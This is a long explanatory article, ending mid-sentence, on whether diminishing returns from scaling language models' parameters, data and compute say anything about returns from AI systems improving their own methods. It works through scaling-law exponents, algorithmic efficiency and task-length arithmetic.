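# Returns on AI self-improvement compared with returns on scaling parameters, data and compute

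## Two ways to make an AI system better

Developers can improve an AI system by scaling it up or by finding a better way to build it. Scaling means training a model with more parameters, data and computing power. It has diminishing returns, with each further cut in a language model's prediction error taking more of these resources than the one before. AI systems now do a growing share of the research into better methods, which could create a loop in which better systems produce still better ones. Some people infer from the scaling results that such a loop would also meet diminishing returns and stall, while others expect it to speed up. Much of the disagreement is about whether returns on scaling are evidence about returns on self-improvement.

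### What scaling buys

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It consists of a long series of additions and multiplications, and its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in that series, often many billions of them. Training sets their values. It takes a passage from the *training data*, mostly text and code, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this with other passages. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations training takes, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

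The *loss* is the model's average error at this task. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and researchers average this over text kept out of the training data. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, and one that always gives it one third has a loss of $\ln 3$, about 1.10. Some researchers instead quote *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, or 4 and 3 in these examples. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI treats the two measures as equivalent and describes most modern AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

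Loss describes a model after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A company could therefore improve the second stage a great deal without changing the loss.

Scaling in the strict sense means increasing parameters, data and compute without changing the model design, the training procedure or the kind of data, so it requires money and chips but no new ideas.

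### Falling returns and ceilings

Take some invented round numbers. Suppose a model trained with one unit of compute has a loss of 3.00, and every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10 percent. Ten units then give 2.70, a hundred give 2.43 and a thousand give about 2.19. This is a *power law*, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. As a formula it is

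$$L = 3\,C^{-0.046}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ the compute. (The exponents that researchers have fitted to real models come later.)

*Elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. Here one percent more compute lowers the loss by about 0.046 percent, so the elasticity is −0.046. For a power law, the elasticity is the same everywhere and equals the exponent. For other curves, it varies from point to point and equals the slope at each point on a graph with logarithmic axes.

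*Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of input adds less than the one before. In the example, going from one unit of compute to ten reduces the loss by 0.30, or about 0.033 per extra unit. Going from ten to a hundred reduces it by 0.27, or 0.003 per extra unit. A power law can also have increasing returns. If output grows as the square of the input, doubling the input quadruples the output.

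It is tempting to hear "diminishing returns" as "there is a ceiling", and that does not follow. Compare two sums:

- 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …
- 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … and 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … start with the same two terms, and in both each term is smaller than the last. The first sum grows without limit, like the logarithm of the number of terms, and passes 7 within a thousand terms and 14 within a million. The second is a geometric series, in which each term is a fixed fraction of the previous one. When that fraction is below one, the total is finite, and here it never exceeds 2. After four terms, the sums are 2.08 and 1.88, and with a bit of measurement error it would be hard to tell from those figures alone which sum has a limit.

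The lack of a ceiling may also matter little in practice. The first sum eventually reaches 100, but only after about 10<sup>43</sup> terms.

Whether there is a ceiling can also depend on the measure used. In the compute example, each tenfold increase cuts the loss by a smaller amount (0.30, 0.27, 0.243 and so on). These cuts form a geometric series with ratio 0.9 and add up to 3, which would bring the loss to zero, its lowest possible value. But if progress is measured as 1 divided by the loss, the same curve grows without limit. A limit on how far loss can fall therefore does not show that ability is limited. That depends on how ability relates to loss, which is a separate empirical question.

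### Improving the method

A better method gets more out of the same resources. Researchers usually express the gain as a reduction in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *algorithmic efficiency*, written $A$, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the same level with a quarter of the compute, $A$ quadruples. By the paper's figures, the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

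*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with ten times the chips and a method four times as efficient can train a model that would have taken forty times the compute under the old method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes efficiency gains as a shift of the whole curve that relates compute to ability. After the shift, a developer can reach the same ability with less compute, or greater ability with the same compute.

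Algorithmic efficiency includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. Better-filtered or artificially generated data lets a model reach a given level of performance with less compute, and Epoch AI suspects that data quality accounts for most of the measured progress. Improving the text a model trains on therefore counts as an improvement in method, while adding more of the same text counts as scaling.

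$A$ is also a rougher number than its definition suggests. Falling prices can be mistaken for better methods. In figures that Willison (2026) reproduces from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell about 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73. The hours of chip time fell only about 220-fold, from 5,376 to 24, and each of the newer chips does far more arithmetic per hour, so the saving in compute must have been well below 220-fold. This fits poorly with the factor of 700, though Karpathy's target was a score on 22 tests and the other target was a loss. The gain also depends on the size of the model being trained. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold gain over a decade with a gain of perhaps 20-fold for very small training runs.

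In practice, companies change the method and the budget together. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026, the loss has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. The graph plots loss against date, and both compute and methods were changing over that time, so the acceleration does not refute diminishing returns to scaling, and the graph alone does not show how much of it came from better methods.

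### When AI does the improving

Until recently, people found nearly all the better methods. AI systems can now help find them, to very different degrees. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the field uses the same terms for quite different ambitions. Three levels of AI involvement matter for the question of returns.

The most modest form of self-improvement is training a model on its own output. For example, the model might write many solutions to a set of mathematics problems, a program discards the wrong ones, and the developers train the model further on the rest. The gain stays in the model's parameters, but it is limited by the quality of the checking. Chen and colleagues find that such training works where a program can verify the answers, as in mathematics and code, and degrades elsewhere. The training procedure itself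 does not improve from one round to the next.

In the next grade, AI searches for better algorithms. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, a language model writes candidate programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the model builds new candidates from the best. People still choose the problem and write the scoring rule. Companies use some of the resulting algorithms in the infrastructure on which they develop AI. Here the method itself changes, which can benefit every later model.

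In the most ambitious grade, AI runs the whole research process. It picks the question, designs and runs the experiments, decides which results to trust, and chooses what to try next. No system does all of this unaided yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that humans' remaining advantage is in judging which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed is what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external test.

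The idea that machines might take over the whole process is old. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

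Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow now looks too strong. Cunningham and colleagues object that even a machine able to do all the research might not produce one, either because new ideas become harder to find or because some other input, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already recast Good's claim as a question about the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself.

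The usual name for this loop, *recursive self-improvement*, has no settled meaning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that everyone uses the term for some feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but that the agreement ends there. Some people count any feedback, while others require enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate definition, under which a system qualifies if it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated version both for later tasks and for further modifications. An agent that revises its own stored instructions could meet that definition without changing its parameters.

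*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes two definitions from Jack Clark of Anthropic that show how widely the term's meaning varies. Clark's "maximalist" version is an AI smart enough to design its own successor, and his "prosaic" version is a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. Two people using different definitions can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

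Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for this reason and ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up even though human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. The loose sense of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems that then help more, is still useful because it covers feedback of any strength, including loops too weak to sustain themselves.

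The invented power law shows how the two kinds of return connect. Put effective compute in place of compute and it becomes

$$L = 3\,(A \times C)^{-0.046}$$

with $A$ equal to 1 for the original method. Doubling $A$ now lowers the loss by about 3 percent, exactly as doubling $C$ does. On the benefit side, then, a better method meets the same diminishing returns as a bigger budget.

Each doubling of $C$ takes twice as much additional compute as the one before, while doubling $A$ takes an amount of research that the formula doesn't specify. That amount could rise as the easy ideas run out, or fall if the improved system does the research itself. Can measuring the return on scaling with the method held fixed help us estimate the return on using AI to improve the method?

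## What scaling laws say about parameters, data and compute

Comparing the two kinds of return requires a figure for the return on scaling, and most of the figures in use come from two studies, published in 2020 and 2022. According to the 2020 study, halving a model's loss takes about a million times as much compute. The 2022 study gives a factor of about ninety, but that is for halving only the part of the loss that training can remove, which helps explain the gap.

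### The 2020 law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide range of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. (The first author is the same Jared Kaplan who wrote about loss for Anthropic in 2026.) The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Where the other inputs were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in each one:

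$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or about $8.6\times10^{19}$ operations. The compute formula applies when the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget.

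To halve the loss, the input with an exponent of 0.050 must grow by a factor $x$ that satisfies $x^{-0.050} = 1/2$, so $x = 2^{1/0.050} = 2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. The same calculation gives smaller factors for the other inputs.

| Input | Exponent | Effect of doubling the input | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | loss falls 5.1% | about 9,100 times |
| Data | 0.095 | loss falls 6.4% | about 1,500 times |
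| Compute | 0.050 | loss falls 3.4% | about 1,000,000 times |

Compute has the largest factor because extra compute has to cover both more parameters and more tokens. The first two rows are also optimistic, since each assumes an ample supply of the other input. If a developer adds parameters without adding data, the gains soon dwindle. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid this. They also found that the network's shape mattered much less than its size. When they varied the ratio of width to depth 40-fold, the loss changed by only a few percent.

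They advised using most of a larger compute budget to increase model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that model size should still grow faster because larger models learn more from each token.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their trends but knew that loss must eventually level off, because text is partly unpredictable. Their formulas also contradicted each other when extended far enough, because the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed for the number of tokens used in training. The two predictions crossed at a loss of about 1.7 and a budget of about $10^4$ petaflop-days, though the budget estimate could be off by about a factor of ten either way. Kaplan and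 colleagues conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Developers have since gone well past that budget, and their models have kept improving.

### The Chinchilla revision

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated how best to split a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained each model size for several lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed budgets and estimated which size minimized loss. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses. All three methods suggested that, as the budget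 grows, parameters and tokens should increase at about the same rate.

The disagreement with the 2020 study came partly from how its models were trained. A training run usually makes large adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones towards the end, and it works best when this schedule ends as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for all their models and took losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this made training on less data look less effective than it is, and so contributed to the advice to favour model size. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and trends fitted to small models did not extend cleanly to large ones.

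To test the new advice, a model called Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher.

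The fitted formula was

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term, 1.69, is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even for an ideal predictor. Suppose a text contains the results of fair coin tosses. Nobody can do better than assigning each result a probability of one half, so the loss on those tokens can't fall below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Ordinary text is also partly unpredictable, because several next words are often possible. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. Together they make up the *reducible loss*.

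For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. For Gopher, it gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99. Gopher's extra parameters lower its loss by 0.03 relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller dataset raises it by 0.09. The formula also implies that scaling one input alone can reduce loss only so far. A 70-billion-parameter model would still have a loss of about 1.77 with unlimited data, and a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of about 1.85 with unlimited parameters.

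### Halving the part that can be halved

What does the formula imply about compute? Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so at a fixed budget one percent more parameters means about one percent fewer tokens. Write $\alpha$ for the parameter exponent and $\beta$ for the data exponent. That small shift lowers the parameter term by $\alpha$ percent of itself and raises the data term by $\beta$ percent of itself. At the best split the two changes cancel:

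$$\alpha \times \text{parameter term} = \beta \times \text{data term}$$

The ratio between the terms is therefore the same at every budget, and as the budget grows they shrink together. Halving the reducible loss means halving both. This takes

- $2^{1/0.34}$, or about 7.7 times, the parameters
- $2^{1/0.28}$, or about 11.9 times, the tokens
- $7.7 \times 11.9$, or about 91 times, the compute.

In symbols, the compute factor is $2^{1/\alpha + 1/\beta}$. Since $1/\alpha + 1/\beta = (\alpha+\beta)/\alpha\beta$, the reducible loss falls as a power law in compute with the exponent

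$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.62} \approx 0.154$$

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) derives the same expression by substituting the best split back into the formula. Each doubling of compute removes about 10 percent of the reducible loss, and each tenfold increase removes about 30 percent.

An exponent of 0.154 is three times the 2020 figure, but it applies to only part of the loss. Under the 2022 formula, how much more compute a model needs to halve its whole loss depends on its starting loss.

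| Change in total loss | Change in reducible loss | Compute needed, 2022 formula | Compute needed, 2020 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 3 | 4.31 to 1.31 | about 2,300 times | about 1,000,000 times |
| 4 to 2 | 2.31 to 0.31 | about 480,000 times | about 1,000,000 times |
| 3 to 1.5 | 1.31 to below zero | impossible | about 1,000,000 times |

These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different text, and losses of 4 or 6 come from models smaller than most of those used in the 2022 fit. But the table shows the effect of subtracting the floor. A pure power law has no floor and requires the same multiple of compute for every halving of the loss, so when researchers fit one to data that does have a floor, they get a small exponent. At a total loss of about 2.5, a third of it reducible, one percent more compute also lowers the total loss by 0.05 percent under the 2022 formula. At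 Chinchilla's compute budget, which is thousands of times larger, the reduction is about 0.02 percent.

Which exponent to use depends on what is being measured. For measuring how much closer a bigger budget brings a model to perfect prediction, the floor should be subtracted from the loss first. The total loss understates the change because most of the remaining loss is noise. Kaplan and colleagues made this point, noting that a small further reduction in the distance to the floor might represent a significant improvement in ability.

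### How firm the constants are

The fitted constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. For Gopher's compute budget, the formula gives an optimal model size of about 40 billion parameters, while the other two methods give close to Chinchilla's 70 billion. The factor of 91 is also sensitive to the exponents. It would be 59 if both were 0.34 and 141 if both were 0.28.

Later work has changed the advice on balancing parameters and data more than the basic form of the law. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data is better. Companies also now depart from the Chinchilla ratio on purpose. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier models train on up to 100 times more data than the ratio recommends for their size. Companies run their models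 a great deal, and a small model trained on extra data is cheaper to run than one trained at the Chinchilla ratio, though it costs more to train.

The floor also depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. OpenAI's recent losses, measured on its own code, are all below 1.69. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and newer models have gone below 0.8. These losses don't contradict a floor of 1.69 for general text, because code is more predictable and has a lower floor.

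The $D$ in the formula also doesn't distinguish between good tokens and bad ones. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's public training recipes paired with each year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, the better data was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, and the better recipes to using 3.7 times. They warn that data quality might matter less for larger models, which have the capacity to absorb poor text. A scaling law fitted to one dataset can't predict such gains, since it describes only the effect of adding more data of the same kind.

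There is still no accepted explanation for why loss follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes this as an open question. Without a theory that derives the exponents, nobody can say how far the fitted power laws will hold or which changes in method would alter the exponents.

### The scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an article for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the most pessimistic conclusion from these numbers. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. By the 2020 law, compute must then grow as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and data as the 11th. Computer scientists seldom regard a problem as tractable when the resources it needs grow that steeply. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and in most areas of life people would expect a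 visible improvement from such an increase.

AI has progressed impressively per year but poorly per unit of resources. Ord's explanation for this paradox is that a big company could afford even thousands of times the compute of the largest earlier experiments, and the possible rewards were large enough to justify the spending. On this view, the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

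Ord adds that the 2022 results are even less favorable to scaling, because on a graph with logarithmic axes the best loss at each compute budget flattens instead of falling in a straight line. A given improvement therefore takes more compute than a power law would predict. This is correct for the total loss. But a floor on the loss would bend the curve even if the reducible part kept falling along a perfect power law, so the bend alone is weak evidence that scaling is getting worse at lowering the reducible part.

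The most important claim for self-improvement is Ord's argument that better methods lower only the constant in front of the scaling relation and leave the exponent unchanged. Ord cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. The reducible loss is proportional to $(A \times C)^{-0.154}$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $C$ is compute, so tripling $A$ cuts this loss by about 16 percent. The next doubling of compute then removes 10 percent of what remains, the same percentage as without the better method.

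If this is right, research moves a developer along the curve faster but doesn't improve the curve's exponent. That reasonably summarizes how most people model algorithmic progress, but Ord doesn't present measurements of exponents before and after an improvement, and there is at least one exception in the history of scaling laws. Suppose a developer follows the 2020 advice, under which tokens grow only as $C^{0.27}$. The data term in the 2022 formula then falls as $C^{-0.076}$, because $0.28 \times 0.27 \approx 0.076$. At large budgets this term dominates, and halving it takes nearly 10,000 times the compute. The 2022 advice doubles the exponent by dividing the same budget differently, which reduces that factor to 91.

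That corrected a mistake, and it doesn't show that new algorithms generally change the exponent. Still, Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to find training methods that would raise the exponents. Theory suggested values nearer one half for simpler cases, and if both exponents reached one half, halving the reducible loss would take only 16 times the compute. Ord also considers higher exponents possible, since people learn from far less text than language models do, which suggests that there is some way of learning that scales much better.

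### Diminishing compared with what?

Two months before Ord's article appeared, the writer Gwern Branwen answered a similar worry in the comments on *The importance of diminishing returns*, an Econlib blog post by the economist Scott Sumner. Sumner argued that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know twice as much after reading a hundred more. News reports at the time said that an OpenAI model had fallen short of the company's hopes, and Sumner took this as a sign that AI was also seeing diminishing returns.

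Branwen replied that nobody in the field should have been surprised by diminishing returns as such. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start", and developers had used the known power laws to plan their models. The useful questions were how quickly the returns diminish, why they do, and how the laws for different inputs interact. For example, more compute can extract more from each token, which slows the decline in returns to data. Branwen's own page, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, reserves the phrase for results worse than the known power laws predict.

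This is a better test than asking whether returns diminish, because a model could fail it. A model might disappoint because its training run was faulty, because it had only ten times its predecessor's compute when earlier leaps took nearly a hundred times, or because it predicted text as well as expected but was no more useful. These explanations imply different things about the next model, and Branwen thought the press reports were too vague to show which was right.

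Branwen and Ord agree on the arithmetic. Ord thinks an exponent of 0.05 is terrible, and Branwen points out that the people spending the money already knew the exponent.

The public figures don't show that scaling has fallen short of its predictions since then. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the faster fall in OpenAI's published losses since early 2026 as confirmation that pre-training, the first stage of training, still improves models. But the figures don't include the compute used to train each model, so nobody outside the company can check them against a scaling law. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden drop. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used chips that had become available in the meantime.

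Anthropic's training compute seems to have grown less than outsiders assumed. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That is less than five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, released in 2023. Under the 2022 formula, five times the compute would remove only about 22 percent of the reducible loss. If McCandlish's figure is right, better methods and later stages of training probably account for much of the improvement since GPT-4.

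### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

The laws above cover only the first stage of training. Since late 2024, companies have also put large amounts of compute into the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This teaches the model to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. The computation it uses while answering is called *test-time compute*, and a user can increase it by letting the model reason for longer.

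OpenAI published an early measurement with o1, its first widely known reasoning model. It plotted o1's accuracy on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians against training compute and against test-time compute. Both plots were roughly straight lines with compute on a logarithmic axis. Ord points out that each further gain of, say, ten percentage points therefore multiplies the compute required by the same factor. If the first ten points take ten times the compute, the next ten take a hundred times the original amount. This is a worse return on compute than a power law would give, although neither relation can hold for long because the score can't exceed 100 percent.

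Scaling after the first stage of training has no equivalent of the 2022 formula. Lu notes that researchers have not agreed on a mathematical form for it, and expects only that something like a power law may appear. One difficulty is that loss doesn't capture the gains from this kind of scaling, so researchers have to use test scores, and how those scores change depends on how hard the questions are.

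The total gains have nevertheless been large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss after pretraining but ability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that ability rises about half as fast among open-weight reasoning models with equal loss as among the best public models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

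Ivanov's estimate combines larger reinforcement-learning budgets with better reinforcement-learning methods and longer thinking, so these figures shouldn't be read as returns on compute. Still, they show that a developer can move to another curve when further gains on the current one require many more resources. Early gains on a new curve often require few resources, but o1's logarithmic lines suggest that later gains require many more.

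### Repeated efficiency doublings

Progress has kept a steady pace even though each step down the loss curve takes several times more compute than the last. Lu argues that this is possible only if efficiency keeps doubling. Compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of arithmetic, which doesn't determine how much time or electricity the arithmetic takes. Better chips, less precise arithmetic, networks that activate only some of their parameters, and better software all reduce the time or electricity needed. Lu's efficiency therefore covers hardware as well as methods, so it is broader than the algorithmic efficiency $A$.

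Suppose a developer has a constant supply of electricity and its efficiency doubles $g$ times a year. Adding up the compute over $t$ years and putting the total into the scaling law gives

$$\frac{\text{reducible loss at time } t}{\text{reducible loss at the start}} = \left(1 + \frac{2^{gt}-1}{g\ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

The starting point is a model trained with a year's compute at the initial efficiency. Lu illustrates the equation with an exponent of 0.063, while the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give 0.154. The choice of exponent greatly affects how long it takes to halve the reducible loss.

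| Efficiency | Time to halve, $\kappa$ = 0.063 | Time to halve, $\kappa$ = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| never improves | about 60,000 years | about 90 years |
| doubles every two years | about 29 years | about 10 years |
| doubles every 16 months | about 20 years | about 7 years |

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. The efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled an estimated every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. An earlier paper, Lu's *The Race to Efficiency* (2025), used an exponent of 0.048 with no lower limit on the loss. It found that cutting the loss by about a third would take some 3,000 times the compute if efficiency did not improve.

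The scaling law is equally steep in all of these cases, but its steepness matters far less when efficiency grows exponentially. If compute doubles at regular intervals, a power law in compute means that loss falls by a steady percentage each year. Efficiency gains are not strictly required, since a developer can also buy more chips and electricity, as companies have done on a huge scale, but that approach reaches its limits sooner.

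The equation takes the doubling rate $g$ as given, and $g$ can't be derived from the exponent $\kappa$. Lu cites the history of Moore's law as a reason to expect an industry to organise itself around regular doublings, but concedes that AI has no agreed pace of doubling.

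## From prediction error to ability and revenue

These exponents all measure how compute affects loss. Customers pay for models that can write software or check a contract, and a lower loss earns money only if it makes a model better at such work. The return on scaling therefore depends on how much compute lowers loss, how much lower loss raises ability, and how much economic value greater ability creates.

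Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along such a chain to get the overall elasticity. In another invented example, one percent more compute lowers the loss by 0.05 percent, one percent less loss lets a model finish tasks that are 16 percent longer, and one percent more task length raises revenue by 1.5 percent. The product is 0.05 × 16 × 1.5 = 1.2, so doubling compute would multiply revenue by $2^{1.2}$, or about 2.3, although the loss would fall by only 3.4 percent. If the last elasticity were 0.2 instead of 1.5, the product would be 0.16, and doubling compute would raise revenue by only 12 percent.

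In the Forethought article on the scaling paradox, Ord raises the possibility that financial returns might rise very quickly with technical measures of quality. If returns rose more than in proportion to spending, each additional dollar would earn more than the last, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Ord does not estimate how prediction error translates into ability or revenue.

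### Long tasks

One reason to expect a steep later link comes from work that takes many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task that fails at the first wrong step. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. The longest task it can finish half the time has length

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

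Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent increases $H$ from about 69 steps to about 693. This tenfold improvement on long tasks would look negligible on a test of single steps.

The same formula gives the accuracy a model needs for each doubling of task length.

| Steps completed at 50% success | Accuracy needed per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70.7% |
| 4 | 84.1% |
| 8 | 91.7% |
| 16 | 95.8% |
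| 32 | 97.9% |
| 64 | 98.9% |

The gain in accuracy shrinks from about 21 percentage points to one, while the length keeps doubling. METR tracks a similar quantity, the *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. Sinha and colleagues point out that the time horizon can keep doubling steadily even as gains in accuracy diminish. They add that employers often pay people for their time, so task length may reflect economic value better than a score on short questions.

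Accuracy is a misleading measure near 100 percent, but replacing it with task length does not make a shallow power law steep. When accuracy is high, task length $H$ is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so the elasticity of length with respect to errors is only −1. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy, for example, cuts errors to a tenth and makes the task ten times longer. If the error rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss under the 2022 scaling law, task length would grow with the same exponent as before, 0.154, and tasks ten times longer would take about three million times the compute. For task length to grow steeply with compute, errors per step would have to fall faster than loss does.

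Older figures from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, illustrate how slow the gains can be. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 percent, and the projection for $1 trillion was 90 percent. If a job required several such programs in a row, spending $1 trillion instead of $10 million, or 100,000 times as much, would raise the longest job with even odds of success from 1.6 programs to 6.6, about a fourfold gain. But CSET also noted that users had already exceeded 90 percent by finding better ways to apply existing models, and that a small improvement could make a valuable new ability possible.

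Sinha and colleagues also tested models on long tasks. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The experiment used four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion.

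All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69. Larger models ran for more turns without an error, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. However, Sinha and colleagues chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family, so the experiment gives no exponent for the chain.

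The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the experimenters rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain different numbers of mistakes. With no mistakes in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes. Models seem to continue the pattern of their own errors, and larger models were no less prone to this.

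Letting the models reason before answering removed the effect and greatly increased how many steps they could complete in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These gains came from a change in training and from extra computation when answering, so they are not returns on model size.

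Adding up numbers is also unlike most work. A programmer who makes a mistake can run the tests and fix it, so one error need not ruin the job. But many real tasks also require making a plan, and the experiment supplied one. The experiment shows that scores on short tests can understate progress, but measuring the size of the return in ordinary work requires a broader test.

### One score from many tests

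A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-term progress. A hard one gives every early model a score near zero, and an easy one gives every recent model a score near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI publishes in rescaled form as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that

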